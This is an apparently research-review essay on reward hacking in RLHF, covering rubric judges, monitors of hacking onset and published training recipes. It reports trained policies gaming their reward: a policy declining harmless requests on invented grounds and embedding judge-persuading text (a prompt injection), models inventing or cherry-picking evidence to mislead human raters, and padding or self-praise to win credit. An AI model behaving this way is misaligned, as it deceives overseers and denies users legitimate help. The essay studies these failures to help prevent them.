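Ensembles multiply the compute needed for scoring, and refresh needs new labels, so several recent methods try to make better use of a single reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from how RL uses the scores. In a common form of RL, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. An error in the reward model does damage when it puts a bad answer above the average, because training then encourages that answer.

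The SignCert-PO method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move each answer's score to the other side of the group average. It then gives less weight to answers that a small change would move. Suppose one answer scores 0.2 above the average and another scores 1.0 above it, and both differ equally from the rest of the group in the features the last layer uses. Moving the second answer below the average takes five times as large a change. If the method halves the first answer's weight, the second keeps 90% of its weight.

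Ono and colleagues tested this on summarization and on general instructions, against standard RL, a cautious ensemble and two other defences. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate according to the gold model in most settings. It needs neither a second reward model nor the original training data, so it is easy to add to an existing pipeline. But it can only discount answers whose scores a small change to the reward model could move across the average. If a reward model strongly and consistently overrates lists, a small change to its last layer won't move a list's score below the average, and the answer should keep most of its weight. The method therefore seems to share the main weakness of ensembles.

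Other studies change the reward model itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares a new design with a standard reward model in best-of-n sampling, with up to 405 answers per prompt. Of the three reward models tested, the standard one gave its selected answers the highest scores, but the gold model scored those answers lowest and the new design's selections highest. However, best-of-n sampling with 405 answers is fairly weak optimization, with a KL divergence of only about 5.

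*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) comes closer to refreshing the reward model continuously. It describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy's internal activations differed noticeably between overoptimized and normal answers, so the method gives the reward model information from those activations during training. If this works at scale, a reward model could adapt to a changing policy before the next batch of labels arrives.

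### When the labels themselves are wrong

Nearly all of these experiments assume that the gold measure is right. Gao and colleagues point out that real training also has a second source of overoptimization, because annotators sometimes prefer answers that only look good. A policy could then fool the reward model and the human evaluators in the same way, and a lab that uses those evaluators as its gold reward would not detect the problem.

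Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used learned rewards to train one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and they trained another model to write programs. The programming reward came from running only the two easiest unit tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. They then paid 45 people to judge outputs from before and after RL, with three minutes per question or ten per program.

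People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, although the outputs were barely more correct. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% for one of the story-question models, and by 18 points for programs. The story-question model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

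This result became well known, but much of it may come from errors in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reward models for story questions never received the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The policy received only about the first tenth of an average story. GPT-4o, which they used to examine the shortened stories, classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. In their reproduction of the original set-up, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

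Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RL, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems fragile even with the errors in place.

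Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was part of the design, since people evaluating answers often can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of using a reward model without access to the source, but it is weaker for the policy, which can hardly learn to be right if the answer isn't in the text it is given. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that RL makes a model more persuasive when it can't be correct, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does the same when the model could get reward by being correct.

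The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. They found that about a third of the programming prompts exceeded the length limit, but they did not retrain the programming model. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The strength of that incentive in a properly built pipeline remains uncertain because neither study measured it there.

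### From small models to frontier runs

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards.

| Study | Policy | Reward models | Gold measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters | 3 million to 3 billion | 6-billion reward model |
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 7-billion reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 770 million for summaries; a small PaLM 2 model for the assistant | 220 million to 3 billion | Larger reward model; PaLM 2 as LLM judge |
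| Wolf and colleagues | 410 million | 70 million and 160 million | 7-billion reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | 4 billion, sampled but not trained | 600 million to 4 billion | 70-billion reward model |

A full four-round run by Wolf and colleagues took about 35 hours on one GPU. The Olmo 3.1 run mentioned earlier, which was far from the frontier, used roughly 4,000 times as many GPU-hours.

Some of the findings have a good chance of carrying over to frontier models. The problem of shared errors doesn't depend on size in any obvious way. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining disagreed about each other's top choices just as clearly at 3 billion parameters as at smaller sizes. It is also encouraging that larger reward models withstand more optimization, since frontier labs can afford very large ones. A larger policy didn't cause overoptimization any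 sooner either. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But they tried only those two sizes, and they cautioned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model strategically. They thought more capable models might do so, and that the scaling laws could then break down.

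The step counts and distances do not carry over. KL divergence isn't comparable between optimization methods, since RL reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. The location of the peak is also extremely sensitive to the coefficients. With α = 1, a β of 0.35 puts the peak at a KL divergence of about 41, while a β of 0.25 puts it at about 403. An outsider who could estimate a frontier lab's β to within 17% either way would still be unsure by a factor of ten about the KL divergence at which gold reward would start to fall. The lab can make a better estimate by fitting the curve to trial runs of its own models and checking the prediction during the full run.

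## Controlled experiments on LLM judges and rubrics

A reward model scores each answer without giving reasons, so when it overrates lists or apologies, developers have no written rule to correct. An LLM judge that marks answers against a rubric uses criteria that people can read and edit, which should make it harder to game and easier to repair when a policy games it anyway. Several research groups have tested this since 2025, mostly by adapting the design of Gao and colleagues. They train a policy against a weaker judge and score it with a stronger one. The rewards in these experiments are all learned, although some of the papers call their LLM judges "verifiers".

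### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion in a prompt's rubric has a weight, w, and the LLM judge answers yes (g = 1) or no (g = 0) to whether it holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn these marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

R = (Σ⁺ w·g + Σ⁻ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe what an answer should do, and the second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe what it should avoid.

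Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for listing the symptoms that need urgent care and 3 for explaining how to work out a dose. A third criterion, worth −2, is for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that doesn't recommend it earns 2 points. If that answer also lists the symptoms but leaves out the dose, it scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

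A rubric like this gives no credit for a confident tone or a flattering opening, so a policy should gain nothing from either. The reward can still be wrong if the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or if the rubric omits something that matters, such as whether the rest of the answer is true.

### The case for rubrics

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their argument for rubrics on a theory about which reward errors do the most harm. They conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors at the top of the scale, where the reward can't reliably distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones.

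Best-of-n sampling shows why this is plausible. Suppose a policy generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model shuffles the worst 90 but ranks the best ten correctly, the developer still gets the best answer. If it shuffles only the best ten at random, the developer gets the best answer one time in ten. RL moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, so it also depends on the reward model ranking the best answers correctly.

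This is difficult for an ordinary reward model because the starting policy rarely writes excellent answers for it to learn from. Developers can use answers from a stronger model, but the reward model may then learn to recognize the stronger model's habits instead of the quality of its answers. For instance, if those answers all end with an offer of further help, the reward model may start rewarding the offer.

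In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues instead have an LLM compare great answers from varied sources and write a rubric that captures what separates them. They say such a rubric should still work on answers from a different model because it is designed to ignore irrelevant features. They report that these rubrics substantially reduce overoptimization and improve the trained models.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the method independently in *Rubric Armor*, for comparison with their own. Across nine test sets, the method's rubrics favored the better of two answers 74.0% of the time, against 70.1% for rubrics that an LLM wrote from the prompt alone. The researchers then trained small policies on each kind of rubric and had GPT-4.1 compare the policies' answers with a baseline model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. After correction for answer length, the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter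 policy rose from 15.6% to 22.8% with the method's rubrics and to 18.2% with the simpler ones.

For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the corrected win rate rose by three points, from 28.9% to 31.9%, while the uncorrected rate rose by about twelve, from 27.7% to 40.0%. Much of the larger gain probably came from longer answers, which suggests that even carefully written rubrics don't prevent a policy from winning a judge's preference through length.

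### Weak judges and strong ones

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested how much the judge matters when the rubric stays the same. In experiments published in May 2026, they trained 7-billion-parameter policies on either about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, supplied the gold reward. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

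Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

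Part of the rise under the weak judge may occur because real improvement slows, which makes mistakes a larger share of new gains even if the policy games the judge no more than before. But the panel's score, which serves as the gold reward, also fell. In the medical run, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end.

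This experiment meets the test of holding compute fixed and changing the reward. The strong-judge run's peak gain was about a third larger than the weak-judge run's. Some of that advantage had appeared by step 200, so the strong judge also produced more improvement per step. But most of it came later, while the strong-judge policy was still improving and the weak-judge policy was getting worse. Overoptimization therefore limited the weak-judge run, though only mildly, since even its final model was well above its starting point.

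The policy earned false credit through ordinary grading errors. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 53,447 of the wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for part of a compound requirement, such as two symptoms where the criterion asked for three. In 35% it treated something the answer only implied as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to write more text that comes close to what rubrics usually ask for.

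Larger policies didn't exploit the weak judge faster. For policies with 14 billion or 32 billion parameters, the share of false new credits in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues found a similar result for reward models, using somewhat smaller policies.

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, shows that the damage isn't always mild. It also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical prompts, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science prompts, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in that run, every answer hit the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

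A developer might use such a weak judge because it is cheaper. *Rubric Dropout* puts the gold judge's cost at 20 times the training judge's, and the training judge has to grade 16 answers to every prompt at every step. A lab can save money by using the expensive judge only for occasional checks, or by finding a warning sign that doesn't require a judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose one such sign. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what rubrics require. In the weak-judge runs, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. Across three sizes of medical policy, stopping then would have lost at most 0.13 points on the panel's 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 for training until the weak judge's score peaked. Moya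 and colleagues' proof that hacks can be invisible in the training record doesn't rule out this method, because the method uses the policy's own probabilities instead of the judge's scores.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The panel's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse.

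| Quality | Starting model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only about 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list what a good answer should include but impossible to list every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The policy met many more of the criteria for what to include and slightly fewer of those for what to avoid.

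However, the models judging without a rubric were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score an answer listing many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This nearly describes the difference between the two policies, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the starting model. The longer answers did contain more false claims, but they contained more claims of every kind. For a given prompt, the share of claims that were false barely changed as the rubric score rose.

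The effect was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41 and the judges preferred the starting model in about 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties. So there is good evidence that the rubric score exaggerated the improvement, but it is less clear that patients would have been worse off with the trained model.

A stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one, and in science it fell by 0.31 points instead of 1.65. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting point when the judges had no rubric.

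### Making rubrics harder to exploit

Yang and colleagues propose a method, RubricArmor, for finding a rubric's omissions before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one of their examples, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

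After up to seven rounds of this, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, about three percentage points more often than rubrics built with Zhang and colleagues' method. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%, barely above that of rubrics written from the prompt alone. Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics also came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, Yang and colleagues didn't track a gold reward during training, and they describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect. The attacks also end before training begins, so the rubrics aren't updated to account for anything new that the policy learns.

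*Rubric Dropout* changes the reward during training instead. At every step, it ignores a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria, using the same subset for all the answers to a prompt. For example, a policy may learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy the criterion "well organized", but it earns nothing for this habit on steps that leave that criterion out. Ignoring half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine.

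The gains at the peak were much smaller. With dropout, the best gold score rose from 67.5% to 69.8% in science and from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine, and the science runs all peaked near step 200 with or without it. A lab that watches a gold reward and stops at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout. Its main benefit is to reduce the harm from training too long, which helps developers who can't check the gold reward often. An alternative that put more weight on the criteria that best separated a policy's answers did slightly worse than the unchanged rubric, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to game.

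### How soon a policy finds a flaw

Researchers don't know in advance which flaws an ordinary judge has. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, avoids this problem with a testbed called CHERRL, which plants a known flaw in the reward. A second judge checks each answer for one feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds it. The first judge's score, without the bonus, serves as the gold reward.

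The experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two sets of tasks with four kinds of planted preference. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the planted preference, at widely varying points in training.

| Planted preference | Instruction-following tasks | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessings | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| A rigid format | Step 301 | Not exploited |
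| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy found a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise in good answers were only a little over half those in other answers. Training for quality therefore discouraged self-praise at first, and the policy took more than 450 steps to find that it was rewarded. The features it found within about 120 steps were roughly as common in good answers as in bad ones.

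Exploitation then spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the shortcut became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of the start. The exception was the rigid format, which took longer to learn because the policy could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked.

Some of the resulting models performed worse than the starting model. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8. Training without a planted flaw raised this to 47.4, but training with a judge that favored self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares two answers, could fail to show this kind of damage. The policy that learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, while its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5.

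These onset times, and the 200 or more steps before gold reward peaked under GPT-4o-mini, are longer than the 10 or 20 steps that Karpathy expected an LLM judge to last. But he was talking about judges that grade partial solutions, and step counts from different runs aren't directly comparable. In the two runs without exploitation, both judges still had a flaw worth half a point. The policy probably never found it because blessings are rare in one kind of task and the rigid format is rare in the other. A run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound, since a longer run or a policy that explores more might still find a flaw.

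In the same testbed, an LLM agent that compared answers from different stages of training, without access to the gold reward, found the start of hacking in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted flaw, though, and a real judge may have many small ones that overlap.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

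The longest of these experiments led to a different kind of failure. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale reported it in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, then trained three policies against them for up to 1,200 steps.

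Training against judges that scored without reasoning first led to the familiar overoptimization. Most policies reached the highest possible score from the training judge, while their gold reward rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four weights that Liu and colleagues tried.

Policies still learned to game the 14-billion-parameter judge when it had rubrics. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write a rubric for every prompt and gave these to the 14-billion-parameter judge, whose agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect. It read the rubric and then gave one overall score, rather than marking each criterion separately as it would for a full rubric reward.

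Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem. When policies were trained with 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their gold reward kept rising alongside the training reward until the end, slowly at first and then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. The judges' accuracy would not have predicted this, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning. Eisenstein and colleagues had found the same weakness in accuracy scores for reward models.

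Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from a policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and all of them declined harmless requests on invented grounds and included text designed to persuade the judge that declining was correct. The policy had learned a form of prompt injection, which Karpathy had thought too fancy an explanation for the nonsense that fooled his judge.

The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular pattern, but the judge still gave such answers high marks.

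The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 judging, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 89.6% of comparisons, which put it just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and above Gemini 2.5. Another policy, trained with a judge that picked the better of two answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, where it was nearly level with OpenAI's o3. These results also weaken some of the evidence for RubricArmor, because Yang and colleagues measured its benefits partly on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

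This result has limits. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so the trick may not work as well on another company's judge. The reasoning judges had also been trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, policies gamed those judges in the usual way and gold reward fell. The most likely explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge also picks up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can also fool the other.

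The gold judge had the same flaw, so both curves rose together, as they would if the policy were improving. People had to read the answers to tell whether it was.

That complicates the good results for strong judges, because Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge is the same model that Liu and colleagues' policy fooled. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs ended before step 500, whereas the scores of the policy at Meta didn't rise sharply until at least step 700. The two set-ups differ too much to predict what would have happened in a longer run, but a few hundred steps without a rising error rate is limited reassurance.

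### What "tamed" can mean

A lab could reasonably say that it has controlled overoptimization if its judge remains reliable throughout the training run. Liu and colleagues' larger judges remained reliable for longer, but none of those that scored without reasoning did so for 1,200 steps. Their reasoning judges needed as many GPUs as the policies did, so a lab that uses such judges has less compute left for training.

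It could also mean that gaming continues but does little harm. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge is the best evidence for this, although the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected are hard to interpret. The strong judge matched medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the rejected credits may be the panel's mistakes. The experts were also marking answers from older GPT-4 models, so this comparison can't show whether the panel would detect tricks that a policy had learned during RL.

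The last possibility is that gaming has only become harder to see. A lab that uses LLM judges for both training and testing can mistake it for success. Human readers would catch some cases easily, since anyone who opened a few of the Meta policy's answers would notice that it was refusing to write essays. The medical answers are more worrying because an answer nearly three times as long as before, with more correct facts and more false ones, could pass a quick check by a human reader. This kind of overoptimization is therefore probably more likely to reach a released model.

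## What published training recipes show about learned rewards and verifiers

The policies in these experiments were small and used only for research. Developers who release the weights of much larger models often also describe how they trained them, and a few give figures for how much of the RL used learned rewards and how much used verifiers. The split matters because a lab can avoid overoptimization either by building learned rewards that hold up under long training or by doing most of its long training with verifiers.

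### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

The most detailed figures are for R1, the reasoning model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated its paper for *Nature*, and the new version passed peer review (Scientific American, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, trained on maths, coding and logic problems using only verifiers. One verifier checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. During 10,400 RL steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

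Guo and colleagues left reward models out of this run because they had seen policies hack them during large-scale RL, and because retraining them would have added compute and complexity.

R1-Zero was poor at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, alternating supervised fine-tuning with RL. The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and reward models only in the last 400. It explains that more steps with the reward models "may lead to reward hacking".

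The difference is even larger when counted in outputs. R1-Zero's verifiers scored 512 outputs per step, about 5.3 million in total. If the final stage of R1 used the same batch size, its reward models scored at most about 205,000 outputs, and probably fewer, because the batches still included maths and code. That is close to the 150,000 samples after which the scores from Anthropic's reward models diverged in 2022, but the set-ups differ too much for the similarity to mean much.

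DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. The earlier model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that the winning and losing answers were about the same length overall. Despite these precautions, DeepSeek didn't trust the reward model for more than a few hundred training steps.

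DeepSeek has published one example of what it interprets as reward hacking. In a run of about 700 steps, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy got worse at programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. DeepSeek's interpretation is plausible, but that reward model wasn't supposed to measure programming skill. The policy could have been getting worse at programming while its answers to other questions really did improve. A cleaner test would have continued R1's final stage for another 400 steps and asked people to compare the answers. Without such a test, the 400-step limit is the developers' judgment rather than a measured peak in answer quality.

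The scores before and after two of R1's RL stages show how much those stages may have contributed. An LLM judges the answers in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, while programs check the answers in the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reasoning-only RL | Final RL stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,534 → 1,687 | 1,746 → 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
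| Arena-Hard | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

The earlier stage, which used no reward models, hardly changed the LLM-judged scores, so the last 400 steps of the final stage probably account for most of the later jump. Part of that jump may not reflect real improvement, however, because DeepSeek had labelled the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The judge that labelled those pairs therefore had much the same instructions as the judge that scored the policy on the benchmark.

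R1 is still the best public example of overoptimization limiting a leading model's training. Guo and colleagues had a learned reward that produced large gains, but they limited its use because they expected it to fail. They report running only hundreds of RL steps on tasks without a reliable reward, and they call scaling RL on such tasks an open challenge. But R1 is nearly two years old, and labs now have much stronger models to use as judges.

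### Repairing the judge during training

MiniMax, another Chinese company, took on the maintenance of a model-based reward, which DeepSeek had avoided. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), published five months after R1's release, describes RL on about 50,000 maths problems, 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems and several thousand software engineering tasks, all with verifiers. An LLM judge, which MiniMax calls a generative reward model, scored answers to another 25,000 prompts. Some of these prompts had known answers that could be worded in too many ways for a program to match. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1.

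MiniMax tested the judge before using it. One test compared best-of-n accuracy, the share of questions for which the judge picks a right answer from n samples, with pass@n, the share for which at least one of the n is right. If a policy gets at least one right answer to 80% of questions but the judge picks a right one for only 65%, the judge misses an available right answer on 15% of questions.

MiniMax's judge nevertheless preferred long answers to better short ones. Before RL began, MiniMax tried to remove this bias by varying the length of the training examples more, adding adversarial examples and changing the judge's architecture. These measures "frequently failed" once RL was under way. Eisenstein and colleagues had similarly found that fixed tests of reward models poorly predicted how the models would perform in RL.

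MiniMax then began monitoring the policy during training, using metrics to detect when answers get longer and earn more reward without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. For instance, if the average answer grows by half and the judge's scores rise, but the share of correct answers stays flat, the policy is probably exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers. MiniMax recalibrates the judge as soon as it detects this. It also clips and normalizes the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores.

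*MiniMax-M1* does not compare runs with and without recalibration, or report how often the judge needed it. The failure of the advance fixes is the more credible part of the account, since a company has little reason to invent it. The method also depends on tracking task success, which is easy for a physics question with a known answer. A short story has no equivalent, so a developer would have to rely on another judge or on people.

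Moonshot designed a more continuous refresh for its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. K2 acts as its own critic. It compares pairs of its answers to open-ended prompts using several sets of written criteria, and the results become the reward. Moonshot keeps training the critic on K2's latest answers to problems that have verifiers.

Suppose K2 writes two solutions to a maths problem, one plain and correct, the other polished and wrong. If the critic scores the polished one higher, the verifier marks that solution wrong, and the update makes the critic give slightly less weight to polish. Moonshot hopes that the critic will then give less weight to polish in essays too. These updates need no new preference labels, unlike the refreshes that Wolf and colleagues tested.

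It isn't clear how far this can work. A critic can learn to reward correctness from maths problems, but they contain little information about whether a condolence letter is too effusive. Moonshot evidently didn't rely on the updates alone, since it also wrote two rules specifically against reward hacking. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, or explain why it is a good answer. The second rule targets much the same self-praise that researchers planted as a flaw in the CHERRL experiments.

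The rules, meant to correct one bias, also created pressure towards another. Moonshot, which knew about this when it released K2, warns that the model may sound too certain because the rules discourage disclaimers like "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer.

Moonshot doesn't report what happens without the critic updates, so the evidence that they work is indirect. K2 won 85.0% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, but this is weak evidence because Liu and colleagues' policy scored higher by declining harmless requests. Better evidence comes from a public leaderboard, where about 3,000 blind votes from people ranked K2 fifth overall in July 2025, ahead of every other open model. That ranking makes it unlikely that K2 badly gamed its critic, but it doesn't show whether the critic updates were the reason.

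### The 2026 recipes

Moonshot extended learned rewards to more tasks in its next generation of models. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (February 2026) describes verifiers for reasoning and agentic tasks, supplemented by LLM judges for chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that make things such as documents. The judges score qualities that a test suite can't measure, including whether an answer has the right level of detail and whether the finished product looks good. A coding agent can therefore receive one reward for passing the tests and another for the quality of its work.

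To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot gives its judges several rubrics for different contexts. This resembles an ensemble of reward models, and the rubrics probably produce shared errors as ensemble members do, at least if the same underlying model applies them all.

The company presents no comparison between one rubric and several, so readers cannot verify that using several helps prevent reward hacking. It did run a comparison for Toggle, a method in the same recipe that alternates between training with and without a limit on answer length. Toggle cut the length of an earlier Kimi model's outputs by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance.

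Other 2026 recipes split the training among several specialized models. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained separate experts for software engineering, web coding, terminal use, web search and general tasks, each with its own RL. Kuaishou then combined them into one coding model through distillation, which means training one model to imitate others. Moonshot did something similar for *Kimi K3* (2026), a 2.8-trillion-parameter model it released in July. According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort.

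Neither company presents separate teachers and distillation as a defence against overoptimization, but the approach could help prevent it. In a single run that mixes all the rewards, the policy keeps training against the judge for as long as it trains on code. With separate teachers, a lab can stop training the general one after 400 steps and train the coding one for 10,000. Distillation is also safer than further RL in one respect, because the student is trained to match the teacher and isn't rewarded for going beyond it. The student would still copy any bad habits the teacher had learned.

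### The case that labs sidestepped the problem

These recipes suggest that models may have improved so much without a published cure for overoptimization because labs moved most of their RL to tasks with verifiers. R1-Zero trained with verifiers for 26 times as many steps as R1 trained with reward models. MiniMax had more than five times as many prompts for its verifiers as for its judge, and it started RL with the verifiers alone. The Olmo 3.1 reasoning run, which also relied heavily on verifiers, was still improving after 28 days. Labs would have less reason to limit their use of learned rewards if models could train with them for as long as with verifiers.

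On this view, models should have improved most where a program can check the answer. Karpathy observed this in April 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*. He contrasted OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbles very simple questions, with its best paid coding model, which can spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. One of his explanations was that code has explicit rewards, since unit tests either pass or fail, while writing is "much harder to explicitly judge".

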